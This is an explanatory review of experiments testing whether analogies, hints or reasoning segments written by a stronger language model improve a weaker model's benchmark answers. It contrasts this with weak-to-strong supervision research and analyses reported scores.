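# Whether a stronger model's explanations improve a weaker model's answers

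## The question and the terms

A capable language model can write an explanation for a less capable one to read before it answers a question. Suppose a weaker model is asked which loss would reduce an atom's mass the least: (A) a proton, (B) a neutron, (C) a nucleus or (D) an electron. It wrongly picks the neutron. A stronger model then writes a short analogy in which the atom is a solar system, the nucleus with its protons and neutrons is the sun, and the electrons are planets in orbit. The weaker model gets the question again with the analogy and picks the electron. Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used this question and analogy to illustrate their experiment in *Boosting Scientific Concepts Understanding*; the wrong first answer is hypothetical.

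The analogy never mentions mass. A reader who knows that the sun outweighs the planets can use it to rule out the nucleus, but not to tell whether an electron is lighter than a single proton. A weaker model that gets this right after reading the analogy either knew it already or guessed, rather than learning it from the analogy.

So even a clear improvement does not show what the stronger model contributed, or whether the result is relevant to the separate AI safety problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The two problems are easy to confuse because they share much of their vocabulary.

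### Models, prompts and test questions

A language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its parameters, the numbers that determine which piece of text comes next. The text a user supplies is the prompt. An explanation changes the prompt but not the parameters, so it can help the model only while it is in the prompt.

Zero-shot prompting means asking the question with no worked examples and no request for reasoning. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the zero-shot prompt contains the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and their version adds one line telling the model to give the reason first and then choose. This can change the answer because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece, including the answer, depends on everything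 written before it.

An explanation is usually judged against two baselines. Zero-shot accuracy is the weaker model's accuracy when it answers directly, and chain-of-thought accuracy is its accuracy when it writes out its own reasoning first. An explanation that beats the zero-shot baseline but only ties with chain-of-thought helps no more than a one-line instruction to reason step by step.

Most of these experiments measure accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each have listed options and a known correct answer. Answers are easy to grade and leave little room for dispute, but a model that guesses at random among four options still gets about 25% right.

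Two such benchmarks come up repeatedly. The easier is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions that examiners had written for American school tests, from third to ninth grade. They put the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong into a Challenge Set. One program searched a large collection of web text for the question together with each option, and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. The other measured how much more often than chance the words of the question and of each option occur close together. A question about which property of air a barometer measures was excluded from the Challenge Set because many web sentences link barometers with pressure. The set does include a question about which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking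 at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

The name "Challenge" therefore means that these school science questions were hard for word-matching programs in 2018. None of the neural models that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing on them.

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is much harder. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts in those fields wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Many evaluators use only its Diamond subset. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes this subset as the 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives human scores of 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access.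 The 65% is probably the score for the full set, because experts should score higher on a subset chosen for correct expert answers. Yuan and colleagues also cite 65% for the full set.

The strongest current models score far above those human figures. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models and lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Saturation matters less for explanation experiments than for rankings of the best models, because an explanation experiment needs one model that gets the questions right and another that gets many of them wrong. Such pairs are still available on GPQA, since GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, scores 30.56% on the same list.

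The choice of benchmark also affects what a gain is likely to mean. Clark and colleagues gathered 14 million science-related sentences from the web and estimated from a sample that these mention knowledge relevant to 95% of the ARC Challenge questions. A model trained on web text was probably exposed to most of the facts that ARC requires, so an explanation may only help it apply them. On GPQA, the weaker model more plausibly lacks the fact altogether. These are presumptions and may be wrong for any single question.

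### Two directions of help

In the explanation experiments, the strong model writes an explanation, the weak model reads it, and the researchers check whether the weak model's answers improve. The experiments involve no training.

The other line of work, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, began with a worry about future models. Developers steer today's models largely through human judgements of their behaviour. If models come to do things that people cannot reliably evaluate, such as writing a million lines of intricate code, those judgements will be weak evidence of whether the behaviour is good. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this problem that researchers could already experiment on, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the future system.

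They first trained a small model on correct labels for some task and recorded its answers on new examples. These answers, including the mistakes, are the weak labels. They then trained a much larger model on the weak labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct labels instead, and its score under this good supervision is the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues had a reason to hope that the large model would do better than the small one supervising it, even though it is trained to copy the small model's labels, errors included. A large model that has already read an enormous amount of text should have a good internal grasp of many tasks. On this view, the small model's labels only have to indicate which of the large model's existing abilities the task calls for, and the large model can then get right even some examples that its supervisor got wrong. The "elicitation" in weak-to-strong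 elicitation means getting a model to use an ability or knowledge that it already has.

The word "teacher" is ambiguous. In both lines of work, the teacher is the model that supplies something and the student is the model that receives it, regardless of which is more capable. Yuan and colleagues modeled their setup on the classroom, where the teacher knows more, so their teacher is GPT-4 and their students are smaller models. Most earlier machine-learning work with teachers and students used the same arrangement or something close to it. Burns and colleagues kept the roles but reversed the abilities, and they note that having a student much more capable than its teacher distinguishes their work from most earlier work. The reversed usage has persisted. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write of a "weak teacher" and a "strong student". The sentence "the teacher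 improved the student's accuracy" can therefore describe two opposite experiments. Using four separate terms avoids this ambiguity.

| Term | What the model does | Relative strength | Common name in the literature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer | writes the explanation | usually the stronger | teacher |
| Answerer | reads the explanation and answers the question | usually the weaker | student |
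| Weak supervisor | gives the answers that serve as training labels | the weaker | teacher |
| Strong trainee | learns from those labels | the stronger | student |

The two directions differ in which model helps the other, not in whether the method is prompting or training, although the two distinctions often coincide. Burns and colleagues also ran a version without training, in which they put five examples with weak labels into the strong model's prompt, and the weak model was still helping the strong one.

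### Measuring how much help gets through

A raw gain in accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how much room there was for improvement. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trainee on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{trainee on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right. The strong trainee gets 80% right when it learns from correct labels and 72% when it learns from the weak supervisor's labels. The weak labels therefore recover 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the trainee only matches its supervisor, 1 if it does as well as it does with correct labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

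The main result of 2023 was that PGR was above zero almost everywhere. On a collection of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model roughly at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Recovery rose to nearly 80% with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded the trainee for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak label. Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could pass 40% when supervisor and trainee were closer in size. The trainee usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This poor result matters because such predictions are a standard part of training chatbots.

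Burns and colleagues also gave a reason why their good results might overstate how well the method works. Their large models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit. A future system's superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit.

Later work has achieved higher PGRs, at least on small models. Wen and colleagues used a weak supervisor with half a billion parameters and a strong trainee with four billion, again on preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and got a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of nine AI agents worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. But a PGR is specific to a pair of models and a task, and this result did not carry over well. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet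 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

The explanation experiments have a natural counterpart, the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{answerer with explanation} - \text{answerer unaided}}{\text{explainer} - \text{answerer unaided}}$$

If the answerer gets 40% unaided and 55% with explanations, and the explainer gets 90% by itself, the gain is 15 points and the share of the gap closed is 15/50 = 0.3. With GPT-3.5 as the answerer and the top model on the Vals AI list as the explainer, a gain of three points on GPQA Diamond would close about a twentieth of the gap. Anyone who reports a share has to say which prompt "unaided" refers to, since the same gain gives a different share with a zero-shot baseline than with a chain-of-thought one. The explainer also has to take the test itself, and Yuan and colleagues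 report no such score for their explainers, so their results include gains but not shares.

The share of the gap closed differs from PGR in its ceiling. PGR's ceiling is the trainee's own performance under good supervision, so a high value means that the trainee is using what it is capable of. The share of the gap closed uses the explainer's performance instead, so the answerer can score a perfect 1 by copying an answer the explainer simply states, without understanding anything. A very high share is therefore a reason to read the explanations.

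### Three claims that need different evidence

An experiment with explanations can support three quite different conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

1. The explanation raises the weak model's accuracy.
2. It does so by eliciting what the weak model already had, rather than by supplying information.
3. The improved answers make the weak model a better supervisor of a stronger one.

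The claim about accuracy is the easiest to test. A researcher gives the weaker model the same questions with and without the explanation and compares the scores. The main difficulties are choosing what to compare the explanation against and using enough questions to distinguish a real gain from chance.

Elicitation is harder to establish, because a higher score doesn't show whether the answerer remembered a fact or just read it in the explanation. In the atom example, an analogy that added "and electrons, like planets, are very light" would have supplied the decisive fact. The analogy as written did not, so a correct answer would be better evidence that the model already knew it. To support the elicitation claim, a researcher needs to know what the explanations contain and what the answerer can do without them. Burns and colleagues use "elicit" differently, to mean a weak supervisor drawing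 out a stronger model's knowledge. Here it means a stronger model drawing out a weaker model's knowledge, and success at this is no evidence that a weak supervisor can draw out what a stronger model knows.

Only the claim about supervision is a weak-to-strong claim in the original sense, and establishing it requires a training run, not just question answering. The researcher trains one copy of a strong model on the answers the weak model gave with explanations and another copy on the answers it gave without them, then compares the two on questions with known answers. More accurate labels would probably help, but they might not. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found signs that a strong model generalizes better when the errors in its labels are hard to imitate. If explanations removed the scattered errors and left the systematic ones, the labels would be more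 accurate, but the remaining errors would be easier to learn.

PGR can mislead in this comparison because helping the weak supervisor changes the baseline. If explanations lift the supervisor in the earlier example from 60% to 70%, and the trained model rises from 72% to 74%, PGR drops from 0.6 to (74 − 70)/(80 − 70) = 0.4 even though the trained model has improved. It is safer to compare the accuracies of the two trained models, or to use the unaided supervisor's accuracy as the PGR baseline in both runs.

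Giving a supervisor better tools is called scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues distinguish it from their own approach, which leaves the supervision weak and studies how far a strong model can go beyond it. Explanations for a weak supervisor belong with scalable oversight until somebody trains a strong model on the results. One of the four methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand combines the two approaches by training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. None of the four methods exceeded 0.23 on chatbot preferences.

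## The analogy experiment on science questions

Until about 2024, researchers mostly evaluated analogies written by language models by asking people to judge their quality. People can judge whether an analogy looks sound, but this doesn't measure whether it helps readers answer more questions correctly. Yuan and colleagues measured that directly by giving the analogies to other language models and scoring their answers. They presented the results in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

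### From question to answer

The experiment takes each test question through four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the question and names one key scientific concept in it, such as "atom".
2. Three annotators, all undergraduates, check the concept and improve it where needed.
3. An explainer writes an analogy for the concept.
4. An answerer receives the question, the options and the analogy, and picks an option.

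The explainers were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B. The answerers were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, Meta's Llama3-8B, and two sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot from an academic group. (The "7B" in Mistral-7B means 7 billion parameters.) All the models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely continuation each time, so repeating a prompt should give nearly the same answer.

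In step 3, the explainer receives the concept but neither the question nor the options. An explainer writing about the atom cannot know whether the question concerns mass, charge or size, so a good solar system analogy can still leave out the fact needed to answer the question. Withholding the options also makes the result easier to judge, because the explainer cannot simply pass on the right one.

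Some information about the question still gets through in step 1. For example, one ARC question is about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. If GPT-4 had named the concept "luster", any analogy for luster would have pointed to the answer.

Step 1 also complicates the comparison between explainers. GPT-4 and the annotators chose the concepts for all three, so a gain from Mixtral's analogies comes partly from GPT-4's choice of concepts. An answerer may benefit just from being told that a question is about, say, contact angle hysteresis, even without an analogy. Measuring one explainer's whole contribution would require letting it choose the concepts as well.

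In step 4, the prompt contains the question and options, then a remark that the question is difficult and that a teacher has explained its concepts with analogies, then the analogy, and finally a request to use it. Neither baseline prompt includes that remark, so the conditions differ in more than the analogy.

### Three forms of analogy

Yuan and colleagues compared three forms of analogy. They illustrate the forms with thermal equilibrium, the state in which objects in contact have reached the same temperature and heat no longer flows between them.

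A word analogy is a single comparison, such as "thermal equilibrium is like a balancing scale." A structured analogy adds a list of matching parts. The hot and cold objects correspond to weights on the scale, heat transfer to the redistribution of weight, equilibrium to the balance point, and the end of heat flow to the scale coming to rest. A free-form analogy is a short prose passage. In the example, children with different numbers of balloons trade them until each has roughly the same number, and the passage then describes heat moving from a hot object to a cold one in a similar way.

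The structured form draws on structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner put forward in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). On this theory, an analogy pairs objects in a familiar domain, the base, with objects in the domain that needs explaining, the target. The reader then carries some knowledge across and leaves the rest behind. What carries over is relations between objects, such as "the planet revolves around the sun". Attributes of single objects, such as "the sun is yellow", stay behind. If the base objects $b_i$ correspond to the target objects $t_i$, then for an attribute $A$ and a relation $R$:

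$$A(b_i) \not\rightarrow A(t_i), \qquad R(b_i, b_j) \rightarrow R(t_i, t_j)$$

Not every relation carries over, however. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but people who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude only that the nucleus is more massive than the electrons. Gentner argues that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit depend on each other. If the planet were heavier than the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system. This is how a reader can learn about mass from an analogy that never mentions it.

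The same process can also produce mistakes. Gentner (2025) points out in *Analogy* that the inferences an analogy invites may be false, so readers have to check them against what they already know about the target. In the thermal equilibrium examples, the balloons stand for heat, so the balloon story wrongly suggests that two objects in equilibrium contain equal amounts of heat. A full bathtub holds far more heat than a cup of water at the same temperature. The scale has a worse problem, because the main thing to explain is the flow of heat, and weight does not move by itself from the heavier pan to the lighter one. Yuan and colleagues used the scale as the worked example in their prompts for word and structured analogies, so every explainer saw it.

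The prompt for free-form analogies has a different worked example, in which hot milk warms a cold mug until both are at the same temperature. This is an example of thermal equilibrium, not an analogy for it. The passage also states the physics directly, including that heat always flows from the hotter object to the cooler one, and it is more than 150 words long despite the prompt's 100-word limit. An explainer that imitates it may well write a plain explanation with an everyday example. At least some of the benefit of a "free-form analogy" could therefore come from ordinary explanation.

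Two of the researchers met this problem in a later study with high school students, *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The team sorted ten passages that GPT-4o had written as analogies and put one in a separate category, "Correct Non-Analogy", because it was an explanation by example. The 2024 experiment has no such category, so nobody knows how many of its free-form analogies were also explanations by example.

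### Scores with GPT-4's analogies

The main results use free-form analogies. These are the answerers' accuracies, in percent, when GPT-4 was the explainer:

| Answerer | ARC, zero-shot | ARC, chain-of-thought | ARC, GPT-4 analogy | GPQA, zero-shot | GPQA, chain-of-thought | GPQA, GPT-4 analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 43.8 |
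| Llama3-8B | 75.2 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 33.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 37.8 | 55.6 | 63.8 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.6 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 24.8 | 18.3 | 27.5 |

GPT-4's analogies beat zero-shot prompting in all twelve cases. They beat chain-of-thought prompting in ten and tied with it in two (Gemini on ARC and Vicuna-13B on GPQA). This consistency is the experiment's best evidence that something in the analogy condition helps.

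The average gain over chain-of-thought across the six answering models is modest, at 2.7 points on ARC and 3.6 on GPQA. The two Vicuna models account for much of it. Without Vicuna-13B, the ARC average falls to 1.6 points, and without Vicuna-7B, the GPQA average falls to 2.5.

Vicuna-13B's rise from 37.8% to 63.8% on ARC is the most impressive result in the table. But the one-line request to give a reason first raised its score to 55.6% without an explainer, which accounts for about 18 of the 26 points. Since one added line helped this much, the model's direct-answer score probably understated its ability.

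Vicuna-7B's nine-point gain over chain-of-thought on GPQA arose mostly because chain-of-thought prompting lowered its score to 18.3%, which is worse than guessing. With GPT-4's analogies it reached 27.5%, less than three points above its zero-shot score. Yuan and colleagues cite the two Vicuna models on GPQA as a case where analogies improve poor performance, and as a reason to explore using analogies to teach models new concepts. The scores are weak evidence for this, because Vicuna-7B was still close to guessing and the other model did no better with analogies than with chain-of-thought.

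Gemini's result on GPQA is more persuasive. Its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 46.4%, while chain-of-thought made no difference, so asking for reasoning cannot explain the gain. Mistral-7B on ARC is another good case. It scored 3.7 points higher than with chain-of-thought and 5.9 higher than with zero-shot, although it did better still with analogies it wrote itself.

These percentages represent fairly small numbers of questions. Yuan and colleagues used 270 questions from ARC, so Gemini's improvement over zero-shot there amounts to one question. They describe GPQA as having 448 questions, but 26 of their 30 GPQA scores correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 153, and hardly any fit 448. If the total was 153, Gemini's 5.2-point gain on GPQA is eight questions.

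### Losses with the other explainers

Yuan and colleagues conclude that free-form analogies help models more than zero-shot or chain-of-thought prompting does. This holds for GPT-4's analogies. For Claude's and Mixtral's it holds much less often, as the gains over chain-of-thought show (in percentage points):

| Answerer | ARC, GPT-4 | ARC, Claude | ARC, Mixtral | GPQA, GPT-4 | GPQA, Claude | GPQA, Mixtral |
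| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 0.0 | −3.7 | −4.1 | +5.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +1.1 | −4.1 | −0.4 | +2.0 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| Llama3-8B | +1.9 | +3.7 | +1.5 | +1.9 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.7 | +1.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | +8.3 | +5.6 | +7.4 | 0.0 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +9.2 | +9.2 | +7.2 |

Claude's and Mixtral's analogies beat chain-of-thought in 11 of 24 cases, tied in four and did worse in nine. Gemini and GPT-3.5 sometimes did better zero-shot, with no help. On ARC, Gemini dropped from 88.9% zero-shot to 85.6% with Claude's analogies and 85.2% with Mixtral's, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 83.3% to 80.4% with Claude's. Across both benchmarks, six scores were below zero-shot, all from these two models.

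This may be partly because a model that already gets most questions right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4's analogies didn't make these two models' answers worse.

There were probably too few flawed analogies to explain why GPT-3.5 and Gemini did worse on ARC with Claude's free-form analogies than with none. Annotators rated 97% of a sample of these analogies as accurate. At that rate, about eight of the 270 would be flawed. GPT-3.5 got eight fewer questions right with the analogies, and Gemini got nine fewer. For flawed analogies to explain this, nearly every one would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the accurate ones would have had to provide no benefit.

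An accurate analogy can also mislead by leaving something out. Shao and colleagues saw signs of this with an analogy for the immune response. It had no errors and covered how plasma cells release antibodies, but it omitted which cells recognize the invader. On a question about this, students who had the analogy were 27 percentage points less accurate than students who had only the textbook explanation, and some of them seemed to believe that plasma cells do the recognizing. Two students said in interviews that they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. This is one question with 22 students in each group, and people may not be a good guide to language models. Still, something similar could happen to a model whose prompt tells it to use the explanation. A researcher could look for it by reading the analogies for the questions that an answerer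 got right only without help.

The harm also depends on which model answers the questions. The same Claude analogies lowered GPT-3.5's ARC score by four points relative to chain-of-thought but raised Llama3-8B's by almost four, more than GPT-4's analogies did. A test with only one answering model could therefore have ranked either Claude or GPT-4 as the better explainer.

### Accuracy and helpfulness

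To check quality, three annotators judged a random sample of 100 analogies from each benchmark. The table gives the percentage they rated accurate:

| Explainer | Free-form, ARC | Free-form, GPQA | Structured, ARC | Structured, GPQA | Word, ARC | Word, GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude | 97 | 82 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixtral | 92 | 79 | 95 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

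Every word analogy passed. The two longer forms did worse, mostly on GPQA, where the concepts include specialist ones such as wettability.

Yet when GPT-4 was the explainer, the answerers scored lower with word analogies than with free-form or structured ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the longer forms containing more information. They suggest that explainers might do best to write a word analogy first and then expand it, to combine the accuracy of word analogies with the information in the longer forms.

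Their explanation is plausible, and the ratings support it. GPT-4's analogies for ARC were 100% accurate in all three forms, so accuracy can't explain the differences between the forms there. Word analogies are also easy to get right, because a bare comparison between thermal equilibrium and a scale makes hardly any claim that could be wrong. For the same reason, it gives the answering model hardly anything to work with. But "more information" could mean a more detailed comparison or more plain science, and the experiment does not separate the two.

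The accuracy ratings may be too generous. Shao and colleagues checked 30 analogies by GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment, for specific errors, such as objects that behave in physically impossible ways or one object that plays two different roles. Only 16 of the 30 had none of these errors, and adding rules against them to the prompt did not change that number. The concepts and prompts were different, but the newer model's analogies were rated 53% accurate and the older model's nearly 100%, which suggests that the two groups of annotators meant different things by accuracy. The analogy with the scale whose weight moves to the lighter side would probably fail the stricter check.

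Annotators also agree less when they judge more than accuracy. Yuan and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.96, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) asked seven graduate students to score analogies from 1 to 3 for coherence, soundness of the mapping and explanatory power. The students' agreement on a comparable measure was between 0.34 and 0.38. It was somewhat higher, at 0.48, when they ranked three analogies for the same concept by how useful they would be for learning.

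### Which model was stronger

The explaining models in this experiment are only presumed to be stronger than the models they help. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the roles without fully evaluating the models, on the grounds that different models may be good at different tasks. Without test scores for the explainers, the share of the gap between the two models that the explanations closed is unknown, and some pairs may not have had a gap. A gap is most doubtful where Mixtral explained to Gemini or GPT-3.5.

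Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) lists scores on the ARC Challenge Set of 96.3% for GPT-4, 93.2% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 85.2% for GPT-3.5, all with 25 worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 and Claude were therefore probably stronger than GPT-3.5 on ARC. If GPT-4's score is taken as 96.3%, its analogies would have closed about a fifth of the gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-4 ((74.4 − 68.5)/(96.3 − 68.5) = 0.21). This estimate is rough because GPT-4's score comes from prompts with 25 examples, while Mistral-7B's scores come from prompts with none and a different selection of questions.

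The same calculation makes no sense for GPQA. Anthropic lists 35.7% for GPT-4 on the Diamond subset, which is lower than the 41.2% Gemini scored without help in the experiment. The two sets of questions evidently differ in difficulty, since GPT-3.5 has 28.1% on Anthropic's list and scored 40.3% in the experiment. Testing the explainer on the same questions in the same format and reporting its score would solve this problem.

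The model that scores best on a test also may not be the best explainer. On Anthropic's list, Claude 3 Sonnet scores 40.4% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of GPT-4, yet its analogies were less accurate on GPQA and produced a smaller average gain over chain-of-thought (1.7 points, against 3.6 for GPT-4's). Answering a hard question and writing a useful analogy for its concept may be partly separate skills. Three explainers are too few to settle this, but the difference is a good reason to measure both skills.

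### Later work on analogies

All these models are old by late-2026 standards. The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions date from June 2023, and the newest models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, came out in spring 2024. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so its results cover only one generation of models.

More recently, Barakat and Kochmar tested 12 models on analogies, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4-Fast. One task was to pair up the parts of two analogous systems, such as nucleus with sun and electrons with planets. Grok-4-Fast paired every part correctly for 78% of the analogies, compared with 62% for GPT-4 and 86% for people in an earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the overall quality of the analogies that the models wrote. It gave the best two models an average of about 2.1 out of 3, with higher marks for coherence than for the soundness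 of the mapping. Newer explainers would probably match parts better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they still write analogies that seem sounder than they are. The study didn't test whether reading these analogies improves a weaker model's answers.

In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), models instead use analogies from other fields to propose solutions to research problems.

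It also matters whether the answerer can follow an analogy. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares people and models on a set of story analogies, which people got right about 85% of the time. When prompted to write hints for themselves, the larger versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 matched or exceeded that. The paper links the advantage to size, which is discouraging for using analogies to help small models, the ones that most need help.

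The closest thing to a follow-up is a classroom test by Shao and colleagues, in which students rather than models answered the questions. The 49 students answered 20 multiple-choice questions on four concepts they had not yet learned. Five students left more than five questions unanswered and were excluded, leaving 44 for the analysis. Everyone had the textbook explanation, and about half also had analogies written by GPT-4o. This comparison is more demanding than the 2024 experiment's, because the analogy has to add something to an explanation the reader already has. The students with analogies did significantly better in biology (p = 0.042) but not in physics, where one of the two analogies contained errors. They were also more confident in both subjects, but their confidence was almost uncorrelated with whether they were right.

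## Passing on reasoning steps or hints

In the analogy experiment, the explainer never saw the question, so it could only supply background. An explainer that sees the question can also point to the next step, write part of the answerer's reasoning, or provide a complete chain of reasoning. A right answer is weaker evidence of what the answerer can do when the explainer has given it more help.

Background knowledge gives the answerer the least information. It can be an analogy or a plain paragraph of facts. None of the studies below tested facts alone, so they can't show how much of a hint's benefit the facts would have provided by themselves.

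### Hints for the next step

*HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested hints on competition mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote an ordered list of hints for each problem, between 8 and 14 on average depending on the test. Models with roughly four to eight billion parameters then tried to solve the problems. Each model received the problem with the first hint, wrote some working, then received the second hint and continued, giving its final answer after the last hint.

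The table shows how many problems each answerer solved. The olympiad-style problems resemble those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AIME is a contest exam for American high school students. The two "small model" columns show results with hints from a 7B model, before and after it was trained on GPT-5.2's hints for 101 other problems.

| Answerer | Olympiad (75), no hints | GPT-5.2 | Small model, trained | Small model, untrained | AIME 2024 (29), no hints | GPT-5.2 | Small model, trained | Small model, untrained |
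| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35 | 59 | 44 | 27 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 52 | 45 | 32 | 6 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 51 | 34 | 20 | 0 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16 | 25 | 22 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

With GPT-5.2's hints, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 32 percentage points on the olympiad problems, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 48 points on AIME 2024. Extra computation doesn't explain this. When Hossain and colleagues had the DeepSeek model solve each AIME problem eight times and took its most common answer, it got only 6 of the 29 right, even though it used almost ten times as many tokens (the short pieces of text models read and write) as it did with hints.

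But GPT-5.2 wrote these hints with the reference solution in view, and people then checked and rewrote them. The gains therefore reflect the work of the solution's writer and the human editors as well as what GPT-5.2 knows. A dozen such hints come close to an outline of the solution, even if none states the answer. Hossain and colleagues also give no score for GPT-5.2 working alone, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap the hints closed.

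The results on AIME 2025 add to this doubt. For that exam, GPT-5.2 had only the final answers to work from, and no answering model gained more than two problems out of 15. Eight repeated runs with one model averaged 9.2% without hints and 8.3% with them. Perhaps much of the improvement on the other tests came from the reference solutions. Fifteen problems are too few to be confident of that, and the two exams may also differ in difficulty.

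The small hint model's hints helped an answerer that was slightly better at the problems than it was. On 74 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the hint model solved 45 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 48. With the small model's hints, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 63, a gain of 20 percentage points. With GPT-5.2's hints, it solved 61.

This looks like a real benefit of dividing the work between two models. During training, the hint model was given partial working from the reference solution and learned to write the next hint. In the tests it had no reference solution, and based each hint on the problem and the answerer's working so far. Most of the gain came from the training, since hints from the same model before training raised the answerer's score only from 48 to 51.

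But the trained model's hints didn't always help. On AIME 2025, the hint model went from two right answers to none when it was given its own hints, although Hossain and colleagues write that the hints "never degrade performance" on that exam. Hints from the untrained model did more harm. When given them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost twelve of its 32 olympiad solutions.

*Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the stronger model's own contribution. In one experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max receives the problem, the answerer's previous steps and its newly proposed step, but no solution. Qwen3-Max identifies the error, explains what to write instead and gives one mistake to avoid. The answerer then rewrites the step and continues.

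On GPQA Diamond, this feedback raised accuracy from 30.3% to 36.9% for a 3B answerer, from 38.9% to 47.0% for a 7B answerer and from 42.9% to 53.0% for a 14B answerer. These baselines already include written reasoning, so the gains are fairly compared with the 3.6 points that GPT-4's analogies added over chain-of-thought, although that result came from older models and different questions. Accuracy also rose for all three answerers on all four mathematics tests.

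Two things could inflate these gains. First, some of the gain may come from good selection, because a separate small model selects which problems get help. It was trained on cases where a related kind of help had fixed or spoiled an answer. Second, Qwen3-Max is instructed not to write the whole solution, but a concrete correction to the last step of a multiple-choice question can amount to the answer.

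### Segments inside the answerer's own reasoning

A hint arrives as advice, which the answerer has to interpret. In the method that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MentorCollab*, describe, the large model instead writes a few words of the small model's reasoning. The process has four steps:

1. The small model writes its reasoning. At a random quarter of positions, the program checks which word each model would write next.
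2. If the words differ, each model writes a short continuation of 16 tokens.
3. The small model, or a small classifier trained for the purpose, picks one continuation. When the small model picks, it doesn't know which one is its own.
4. The small model carries on from there.

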